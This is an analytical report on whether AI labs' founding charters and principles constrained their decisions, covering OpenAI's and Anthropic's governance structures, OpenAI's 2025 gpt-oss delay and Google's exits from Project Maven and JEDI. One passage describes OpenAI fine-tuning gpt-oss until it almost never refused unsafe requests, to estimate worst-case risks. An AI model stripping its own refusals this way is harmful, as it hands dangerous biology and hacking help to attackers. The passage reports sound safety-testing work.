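# When founding commitments constrained AI lab decisions

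## What counts as a founding commitment

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems have made promises about what they would and would not do with the technology. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Seven people who left OpenAI in 2020 founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021 with a similar purpose. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, was already a large business when it published its AI Principles in June 2018, including a list of applications it would not pursue.

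A founding commitment is a promise in a company's charter, corporate purpose or early principles. It constrains the company when the company would have made a different decision without it. Many of these promises later weakened, but in a few cases such promises seem to have constrained the company: Google gave up military work, OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, and Anthropic turned down the Pentagon. Whether the promises caused those decisions depends partly on what kind of promise each company had made and on who could have held the company to it.

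### Four forms of promise

A nonprofit charter gives a promise its firmest legal footing. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the document that creates an organisation and fixes its purpose. *An Open Letter*, which the campaign Not For Private Gain sent to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes OpenAI's purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". A nonprofit has no stockholders to demand a return. Its directors must pursue the purpose, and at OpenAI they also choose their own successors, as the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. If the directors fail, the attorneys general, whom Not For Private Gain called OpenAI's "primary regulators", can act on the public's behalf. An ordinary citizen who thinks OpenAI has abandoned its purpose can do little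 beyond petitioning them, as the letter did.

The OpenAI Charter is a different document, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. In it, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, and company directors normally owe it to the company and its stockholders. In the most unusual clause, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI judges which rivals qualify, and the Charter gives them no way to make OpenAI stop competing.

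The Charter gained some legal force in 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money. OpenAI announced that the arm's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the Charter's aims, and that investors and employees would sign agreements acknowledging this. Investors also received a notice, which Fried and Reiter reproduce, advising them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Since 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the business, according to Altiorem's summary of *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*.

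A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by its outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, its certificate commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

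Under the same statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth of stock if that is less. Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 therefore greatly lowered the threshold for suing. At the offer price of $83, the shares outstanding were worth about $1.1 trillion by the count in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A 2% stake would have been worth $22 billion, while the $2 million threshold required only about 24,000 shares.

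Winning such a suit is harder than bringing one. Directors satisfy their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the certificate provides otherwise, directors who get the balance wrong but have no conflict of interest have not acted in bad faith or disloyally, the failings that usually expose directors to personal damages. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the benefit, measured against standards the board picks, but it need not show the report to anyone else.

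The public benefit corporation form mostly protects directors who already want to keep a promise. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave an example in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Suppose Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. His offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties to stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the harm to the public too, but they could still have sold. Because directors have that choice, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) seems only half right in calling Anthropic's status "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation or Google's old motto "Don't be evil". It is a bigger deal than a motto, but public officials can defend a nonprofit's purpose, while only stockholders can sue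 over a benefit corporation's, and they have the most to gain from ignoring it.

Google's motto is an example of the third form, the published principle. Google featured it in the prospectus for its 2004 stock offering, but it was never legally binding. Nobody outside the company could enforce its 2018 AI Principles either. Outsiders could embarrass Google over a breach, and employees could protest or resign, but Google could still remove the principles' list of excluded applications, which it did in February 2025.

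A company can also publish new principles without withdrawing the old ones, as OpenAI did in 2026. According to Demystify's blog post *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed*, the new text omits the 2018 Charter's sentence about fiduciary duty and its clause about assisting a rival, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a newer promise of this type on the day his company listed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems are safe, and "will not bend to either business or political pressure". Breaking such a pledge would hurt Anthropic's reputation, perhaps seriously, but the public would have no right to enforce it.

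Operating policies are the rules that staff apply when they take on a customer or release a model. They include usage policies; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to its models' measured capabilities; and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each requires. The company writes these rules and can rewrite them. A use limit, which bans a customer from using a model in particular ways, gains some force once the company and the customer sign a contract that contains it. The company can then hold the customer to the limit, but the contract doesn't oblige the company to insist on it when they renegotiate.

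### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic thought that benefit-corporation status was too weak by itself. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2023 account of its governance, explains that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. The status let directors weigh the public interest but did not make them accountable to anyone for doing so. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which mainly gives them the power to elect and remove directors.

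Morley and colleagues, who helped to design the trust, describe a power to choose directors that grows in stages, from one of five to a majority of three. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees appoint their successors after consulting the company. By October 2026 the trustees were the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the think-tank head Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, who had recently joined (UA.News, *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*). One seat was empty. The trust acts only through the board seats it fills. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), and it does not manage the company's daily business.

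Anthropic's "failsafe" provisions also let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch and note that its full details are not public. They think it makes the trustees less dangerous to investors but also more likely to do too little. Outside readers have struggled to work out how strong the trust is. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the concern that stockholders could override it. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined the certificate as it stood before the listing and concluded that Anthropic cannot disempower the holder of the Class T stock as long as that stock exists. The writer added that this reading "seems crazy". The two posts do not settle the question, and the certificate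 has changed since.

The stock market listing created a second centre of control. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, Anthropic announced that it would issue a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters submitted to stockholders generally. The founders together own only about 10% of Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a majority of the seven decides how to cast the vote, and the arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three.

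The two powers mostly apply to different decisions. The founders can vote in the election of every director except the Class T directors, and the trust has no vote on general stockholder matters. Since the Class T directors hold four of the seven seats, the trust looks like the stronger party.

The trust's majority depends on a fourth seat that it does not fully control. According to the account that Boston 25 News carried, the trust elects three directors outright, and the other stockholders, among whom the founders have the majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The trust's formal majority helps give the founders this check on the trust. Because the trust has power over a majority of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company"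 under Nasdaq rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that this status exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president and co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee.

As long as the trustees and founders agree, no outside stockholder can outvote them. If they disagreed, each side would have chosen three directors, and both would have accepted the seventh. Counting blocs this way is crude, because directors must use their own judgement rather than act as delegates. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* says that what would happen if the trustees decided the founders had lost their devotion to safety is one of the "murkier aspects" of the design. The founders' share may also change the failsafe. The other stockholders hold 49.9% of the general vote, so if the Class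 F share counts towards the supermajority, investors and founders now need each other to override the trust.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms earlier in 2026, before the listing created the founders' share. The only formal structures behind that decision were the trust and the benefit-corporation purpose.

### Founding and derived commitments

Two honest directors could disagree about whether a purpose like "the long-term benefit of humanity" allows a particular contract. In practice, the decision often depends on a derived commitment, a narrower policy that a company adopts later and presents as carrying out its founding purpose. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the limits on military use that the company defended in 2026. Google's AI Principles are a borderline case. Google was two decades old when it wrote them, but they were among its early formal rules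 on AI, so it seems fair to treat them as founding commitments for that part of the business.

This report examines both the commitments stated in founding texts and the policies derived from them. The founding texts explicitly forbid so little that leaving out derived policies would leave few decisions to study. But a derived policy is easier to escape, because a company can edit it shortly before an inconvenient decision and still claim to have kept to its founding purpose. If a derived policy survives a costly test, that is some evidence that the founding purpose constrains the company's decisions, while rewriting the policy under pressure is evidence against this.

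Many people expect all such promises to erode. Fried and Reiter describe this as the standard critique: the people who guard a mission will give way to those on whom the company depends, including investors, business partners, powerful founders and employees who hold stock. By their account, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, concluded that a slide towards profit-seeking may be "inevitable". The sums involved make that plausible. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal. Competition adds to the pressure, since a rival can take any business that a more scrupulous company declines. OpenAI's stated goal also changed. Its tax filings for 2016 to 2019, reviewed by Fortune (2026), gave the goal as benefiting humanity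 "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a phrase OpenAI dropped around the time it restructured to take in investors. Fried and Reiter themselves think that guardians can also do too much, and Gadinis (2026) describes the legal position neutrally in his teaching slides: a company's form "widens the freedom to choose" without guaranteeing the choice. If the erosion view holds without exception, the apparent counterexamples should turn out either to have required little sacrifice or to have suited the company anyway.

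## How to tell commitment from other motives

To say that a commitment constrained a lab is to say that, all else being equal, the lab would have acted differently without it. Nobody can observe what the lab would have done, so the evidence is always indirect.

To claim that a founding commitment changed a decision, one has to say what the lab would otherwise have done. "OpenAI would have been less careful" is too vague to check, while "OpenAI would have published the model in the middle of July" gives a specific act and date. It also matters whether one imagines the lab without the document or without the people who wrote it. Those people often still run the lab, and presumably they meant what they wrote, so they might well make the same choice without the document. In that case their convictions explain the choice, and the document only recorded them. The difference matters when those people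 leave, because a promise that really constrains a company should also constrain successors who don't share their convictions.

### Rival explanations

Commercial advantage is the most obvious alternative to commitment, because a lab that gains from restraint has a reason to exercise it with or without a promise. Refusing one customer can win others, and withholding a model can keep its methods from competitors. A lab may also profit from seeming to have built something dangerous, because the warning advertises how capable the system is. Critics alleged this when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019.

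Concern for reputation is harder to separate from commitment. Google had a search business to protect when it kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public in 2022, and a chatbot that invents facts would have embarrassed the company even if it had never published any principles. But breaking a pledge adds the embarrassment of looking hypocritical. If a lab backs down to avoid that, its commitment has constrained it, even if the lab was only protecting its reputation.

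Staff pressure and legal exposure are ambiguous in the same way. Employees who threaten to resign over a weapons contract may simply object to weapons, or they may have joined because of the company's principles and now be holding their managers to them. Lawyers may advise against a release because injured users could sue or because the release would breach the charter. Either kind of pressure is a rival explanation for the decision if it would have been about as strong without the promise. Otherwise, it is how the promise influenced the decision.

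A lab may also delay a release because the product isn't ready, which is probably the most common reason. Companies routinely postpone products that are too slow, too expensive to run or worse than a competitor's, and announcing a safety review looks better than admitting that a product doesn't work yet. Outsiders can't always tell the two motives apart, because a model that readily gives dangerous answers is also, in a sense, unfinished.

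### Six tests

Six questions help to separate these motives:

1. Did the commitment predate the decision?
2. Do records from the time cite it?
3. Did the choice cost the lab something it could have had?
4. Did rivals without the commitment choose differently?
5. Did the restraint end when the lab met its stated condition, or when a competitor shipped?
6. Could anyone enforce the commitment?

Dates can rule out the claim that a commitment caused a decision if the decision came first, but they can rarely confirm it. The big labs have published so many principles that almost any decision will fit one of them, and a lab can edit a policy derived from its founding commitments just before making the decision.

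How well a record shows commitment depends on whom it was written for. A lab can easily invoke its mission in a press release, whatever its motive. An internal email in which a manager argues for going ahead, and loses because of the policy, is much better evidence, since the manager wasn't writing for the public. Such emails usually become public only through lawsuits and leaks.

What a lab gave up helps show whether it would have acted differently without its promise. If it could not have won the contract or sold the model anyway, the promise prevented nothing. The relevant loss is the one the lab expected when it decided, because a refusal that turned out to be ruinous may have seemed minor at the time.

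If a company with a founding commitment turned down a contract and a similar company without one accepted it, that is some evidence that the commitment made the difference. The comparison is rough because companies also differ in many other ways. A start-up that is short of customers, for example, will accept work that a rich incumbent can ignore.

How a restraint ends can reveal as much about a lab's motives as how it began. A lab that says it is waiting for a safety test should release the model once the test is finished, whatever its competitors do. If it releases the model days after a competitor releases one, with the test incomplete, competition probably determined the timing.

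Whether a promise can be enforced is weak evidence about anyone's motives, but it helps in judging whether the promise mattered. A lab can keep an unenforceable promise out of conviction, but an enforceable one can restrain even managers who would like to break it, so it is more plausible from the outset that it mattered.

### How much each clue proves

Political scientists have a similar problem when they try to explain a single war or election. One of their methods is process tracing, which means searching within one case for evidence that would distinguish between explanations. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests. Stephen Van Evera devised them, and Andrew Bennett classified them by whether passing them is necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation.

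An explanation must pass a hoop test to stay under consideration, but passing does not confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms an explanation, but failing does not eliminate it, since a suspect can be guilty without being caught holding the gun. Passing a straw-in-the-wind test is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish an explanation, and the result only slightly changes how likely it is. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. Bennett thinks single tests of that strength are rare in social science.

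Collier illustrates these tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse's trainer is found dead. A stranger named Simpson had been lurking around the stable and owned a possible murder weapon. He therefore passes one hoop test, which proves very little. But the stable boy had eaten a curry laced with opium, and only a member of the trainer's household could have chosen curry to hide the taste. Simpson fails this second hoop test, which eliminates him as a suspect.

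Of the six questions above, the one about dates is a hoop test. A private record can be a smoking gun if it shows that the lab wanted to go ahead and stopped because of the promise. The other questions mostly yield straws in the wind, although several that point the same way add up. Collier warns against using the categories rigidly, because the same clue can fall into different ones depending on what else the investigator assumes. For example, evidence that a lab gave up nothing rules out the claim for an investigator who is sure the lab had no real alternative, but only weakens it for one who isn't sure.

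A company can have four reasons for one decision, so ruling out three of them does not establish the fourth. Holmes can identify the horse as the killer by ruling out Simpson and the trainer himself only because the suspects exclude one another. Bennett noted in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* that a smoking gun affirms one explanation without excluding others, so good evidence for one motive doesn't rule out the rest either. In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits Sherry Zaks with widening the method to cover rival explanations that can be true together.

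Commitment is hard to tell from other motives when each motive would have been sufficient alone. Suppose a lab withholds a model that its policy forbids it to release and that is also too expensive to run. Either reason alone would have stopped the release. By a strict counterfactual standard, the policy did not constrain the lab, even if its managers discussed nothing else. But that conclusion depends on knowing that the expense alone would have been enough. The managers themselves may not know this, because the policy settled the matter before they had to decide. When the evidence shows only that both motives were present, it may be impossible to tell whether the policy constrained the lab.

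### OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025

OpenAI twice delayed a model in the summer of 2025, and the delays make a good test case because several of these motives were plausible at once. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its weights (the numerical values it learned in training), run it and alter it. OpenAI had not released a language model this way since GPT-2. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the plan on 31 March, he promised to evaluate the model under the company's Preparedness Framework. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), he added that OpenAI would "do extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release". Two weeks later the company updated the framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with the company's mission and presents the policy as a way of pursuing it, which makes the policy a derived commitment. It was in place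 before either delay.

OpenAI planned to release its open-weight model by the end of June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On 10 June, Altman postponed it until later in the summer. He said the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing" that needed a bit longer, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model*. He did not mention safety. Unless he was hiding something, OpenAI delayed the release to make a better product, and the commitment played no part in the decision.

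The second delay came on 11 July, when the launch was due the following week. This time Altman said that OpenAI needed to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long that would take. He wrote that once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led the research, made the same point in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), saying that this model "can't be deprecated".

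On the day OpenAI announced the second delay, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a much larger open-weight model with impressive coding abilities. Gizmodo reported speculation that OpenAI feared being outshone, and an unconfirmed rumour that it had found "a big issue just before release". Nobody said publicly whether the issue concerned safety. At the end of July, after several more Chinese releases, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wondered whether OpenAI was waiting until its own model was notably better. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, 25 days after announcing the second delay.

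OpenAI published some demanding safety tests with its gpt-oss models. Developers of open models had tended to report how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is of limited use when an attacker can retrain it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI took the role of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The company first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then the company trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

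Under the framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged an earlier model, o3, to be below this threshold. On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

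Three sets of outside reviewers also checked the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. One reviewer was METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) describes a deliberately narrow review in which OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account. METR urged OpenAI to set out clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

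The safety explanation for the July delay meets the minimum conditions for being credible. OpenAI made the promise before the delay, Altman's stated reason matched it, and OpenAI did continue testing. Its comparisons include Kimi K2, so at least some of the work took place after 11 July. If OpenAI had published no new tests, the explanation would be hard to take seriously. But OpenAI has published no conclusive evidence, such as an internal message from early July showing a finished model, a launch team ready to go and a safety team asking for more time. Some of the testing also predates the delay, because the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio had completed its analysis before Kimi K2 appeared. Wallace and colleagues ran their experiments on a "near-final" version of the model, so OpenAI was still changing it after the safety work had begun. The delay could therefore also have happened because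 the model wasn't ready.

The delay hurt OpenAI, though probably not much. It was giving the weights away, so it lost no sales of the model. But it wanted developers to build on its models, as Fortune (2025) reported, and for a few weeks those developers had new Chinese models to try instead. Moonshot released a model while OpenAI waited, but it may just have been ready sooner.

It is hard to tell whether the restraint ended because OpenAI had met its condition or because competitors had shipped, since the competitors' models became part of the safety case. OpenAI asked both whether gpt-oss could reach High and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. At first the main comparison was with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Then two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking,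 came out. According to OpenAI, they were good enough that gpt-oss no longer advanced the state of the art by much. The finding about High did not depend on these models, but under the second standard each rival release made releasing gpt-oss easier to justify. METR had no say over the launch, and outsiders could not check the results against the thresholds because they had never seen them.

The commitment quite plausibly shaped what OpenAI tested and published. The evidence is mixed on whether it also caused the July delay.

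### Combining the evidence

Bayesian updating is a way to combine evidence that points in different directions. One starts with a prior, the probability of the claim before looking at the evidence. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio: how probable that evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

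where the odds are the probability of the claim divided by the probability that it is false. A smoking gun has a very high ratio, and a failed hoop test has a ratio near zero. Collier's addendum recommends Bayesian tools for this reason, since they replace four boxes with a continuous scale.

We can use illustrative numbers to show how evidence changes the probability that, without its safety commitment, OpenAI would have released the model in mid-July. Companies mostly delay products for ordinary reasons, so we set the prior at 0.30, which gives odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. We assume OpenAI was four times as likely to continue its tests and publish them if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying by 4 raises the odds to 1.71 and the probability to 1.71/2.71, or 0.63. Kimi K2 was also released on the day of the delay. That could be a coincidence, but it is more likely if OpenAI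 was reacting to a competitor, so we give it a likelihood ratio of 0.5. This lowers the odds to 0.86 and the probability to 0.46.

That probability is close to even, and it is sensitive to the guesses. If the ratio for the published tests is 2 instead of 4, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the probability returns to 0.30. The lower figure is plausible because Altman had promised extra testing in March, and OpenAI might have published the results whatever the reason for the delay. Altman's announcement of safety tests and the tests themselves are also closely related, so multiplying by 4 for each would double-count evidence and give a probability that is far too high.

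## Google leaves Project Maven and the JEDI bidding, 2018

Google's retreat from military work in 2018 is the earliest of the cases. On 1 June the company told staff that it would not renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video. On 7 June it published its AI Principles, and in October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The principles alone don't explain either decision, because Google announced the drone decision before it published them and had other good reasons not to bid for the cloud contract.

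### Drone video and a way into the Pentagon

Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, created Project Maven in April 2017. According to Air University, a US Air Force institution, its first task was to help analysts cope with the volume of video the military collected every day. Maven used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to pick out things like people and vehicles for an analyst to check.

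The early software was poor. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, said that the software assessed each frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and that the first users, in Somalia, soon stopped using it. Even at a later stage, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*.

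Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, had wanted Google's best researchers. By Manson's account, he tried two of Google's AI laboratories, DeepMind and then Google Brain, without success. Google Cloud, which sells computing to other organisations and was looking for customers, took the work. Cukor hoped it would supply both the recognition software and what Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war", a map that would display the results.

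Google insisted that the work was "non-offensive". In an interview with Bloomberg's Mark Bergen, Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, gave the example of spotting landmines. But the same software could help an analyst find a person for a drone to kill. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* lists "winning wars with computer algorithms" among the topics its intelligence officials had been discussing.

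Google signed the Project Maven contract in September 2017 as a subcontractor to the Virginia company ECS Federal. The terms barred either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. The best evidence of the contract's value is the internal emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Greene later told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million.

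Black also wrote that, as the program grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this as Google's expected revenue, but it could also mean the budget of the whole program. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018), a New York Times report in The Bend Bulletin, describes the forecast as a "$250 million-a-year project". In that case, if Google had kept its 50% to 60% share from the first deal, it would have received $125 million to $150 million a year. Even the full $250 million was less than a quarter of 1% of Google's 2017 revenue of $110 billion.

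Maven was probably valuable to Google mainly as a way into the Pentagon. Black called it "directly related" to the military's move to cloud computing, which was about to produce a far larger contract. She also reported that the Pentagon was speeding up the security certification that Google's cloud needed for government work, which she called "priceless".

### The protest and the principles

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. By early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*), and the total later reached about 4,000. The letter demanded that Google cancel Maven and "draft, publicise and enforce a clear policy" against ever building warfare technology (quoted in ITPro's *Google publishes ethical code for AI following Project Maven fallout*). About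 a dozen employees resigned. More than 700 academics had signed a letter of their own by the start of June, according to The Intercept.

Greene told her division on Friday 1 June that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the AI Principles the following Thursday. In his post on Google's blog he called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

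The document has two parts. Seven objectives describe what Google wants from its AI, such as social benefit, safety, privacy and accountability to people. A separate list, which Google removed in February 2025, names four kinds of application that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would go ahead where it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks";
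- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone to do so;
- surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies with a purpose that goes against broadly accepted human rights and international law.

Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in areas including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

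This was much less than the staff had asked for. A ban on "warfare technology" would plainly have covered Maven, but the published list may not. Someone could argue that the principal purpose of software that labels drone video is to inform analysts, even if some of them then choose targets. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Google had not specified which weapons had injury as their principal purpose, or which norms of surveillance it meant.

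### Why Google gave up Maven

Google announced the decision six days before it published the principles, so the published version can't have caused it, but an unpublished draft could have. There is good evidence that a draft existed. In April, Greene told a staff meeting that Google was drafting ethical principles, according to Fortune (2018), citing Defense One. She regretted that Google had signed the Maven contract without any, and promised that it would take on no more such work until they were in place. By the end of May, Google was telling reporters that the principles would rule out the use of AI in weaponry.

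In a post on Google's blog on 7 June, Greene dated the idea even earlier, writing that Google already "saw the need for a set of principles" when it first considered the contract. If so, Google signed despite seeing that need. In the leaked emails from September 2017, her colleagues worried about publicity. Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, wanted to promote the deal as ordinary cloud business and "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI", as SiliconANGLE quoted her. These emails are only a small part of what Google's managers must have written, so someone may have raised the need for principles elsewhere. Still, Bergen reported in May 2018 that the backlash had prompted Pichai to act, and that he and his lieutenants were drafting the principles. The protest probably led Google to turn a vague idea into written principles.

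If so, the protest caused both decisions. The staff had demanded an end to Maven and a written policy, and within a week Google mostly met the first demand and partly met the second. We would expect the two decisions to coincide even if neither affected the other.

The claim that the draft required Google to leave has another problem. Google kept working on Maven until the contract expired, and Greene wrote that it would do so in a way "consistent with our AI principles". If the existing work was consistent with the principles, it's unclear why more of the same work would have breached them. Google could reasonably reply that a company should honour a contract it has signed but need not sign another. However, Google did not say which of the four exclusions a new contract would have broken.

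Greene reportedly gave her staff a simpler reason. The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018) reports that she said Google was reversing course because of the backlash. Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018) reports that she said the backlash had been bad for the company. These aren't independent confirmations, since Gizmodo broke the story and The Next Web was relaying its report. Greene's staff also included some of the protesters, and she may have wanted them to feel they had won. Even so, a remark at an internal meeting is better evidence of Google's reasons than a blog post written for customers, and it fits the other events of that spring.

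By leaving, Google gave up a small contract and hurt its chances of winning bigger ones. It also angered people in Washington just as it was trying to sell more to the government. Pichai had to meet senior defense officials that autumn to ease tensions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race*. But continuing also carried risks. Members of Google's AI team told managers that military work would make it harder to recruit, and business-minded officials worried that the protests would put the Pentagon off. Amazon and Microsoft were happy to take Google's place, according to Kraus, so Google differed from them in some way.

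An older and looser commitment than the AI Principles may have influenced Google's decision to leave Maven. The petition cited the company's motto, "Don't be evil", and its history of avoiding military work. When Google bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2013, before it had any AI Principles, it agreed to honour the firm's military contracts but not to seek new ones from the Pentagon. It did almost exactly the same with Maven five years later. Staff who had joined a company like that could feel that Maven broke a promise to them, and if that promise made the protest larger or angrier, it helped to change the decision. How much it helped is hard to say, because some employees would have objected to drone warfare wherever they worked, and many disliked the Trump administration.

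Google's staff, perhaps with help from the motto, constrained its decision on Maven, and the AI Principles probably did not. Staff can enforce a commitment this way only while they can organise and the company fears losing them. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) that Google responded to the episode by closing many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

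### Why Google did not bid for JEDI

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, or JEDI, was to move a huge quantity of the Pentagon's data to a commercial cloud over as many as ten years. Google withdrew on 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due. This time the AI Principles had been public for four months, so the timing is consistent with the claim that they caused the withdrawal.

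In a statement quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Google drops out of Pentagon's US$10 billion cloud competition*, a Google spokesman gave two reasons for not bidding on JEDI. Google "couldn't be assured that [the contract] would align with our AI Principles", and parts of the contract were "out of scope with our current government certifications". He added that if the Pentagon had opened JEDI to several vendors, Google would have offered "a compelling solution for portions of it".

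JEDI could credibly have conflicted with Google's AI principles. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, had said that the system would "revolutionize how we fight and win wars", and officials expected to build future military systems on top of it. The winner might have had little control over these uses. If the contract had been split among several vendors, Google could have taken only the parts that suited its principles, whereas a sole supplier would have had to provide the computing for everything, including any weapons work. On this reading, Google's complaint about the single-vendor terms was partly ethical.

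Google's objection to the single award was also commercial, and IBM, Microsoft and Oracle all raised it too. Competitors worried that the Pentagon had written requirements only Amazon was likely to meet. Amazon had provided the CIA's main cloud for years, and Bloomberg counted $600 million of classified CIA work since 2014. Google's cloud was not certified for classified projects in May 2018. On the day of the Maven announcement, before anyone outside the company had read Google's AI principles, SiliconANGLE wrote that the single award made Google unlikely to win.

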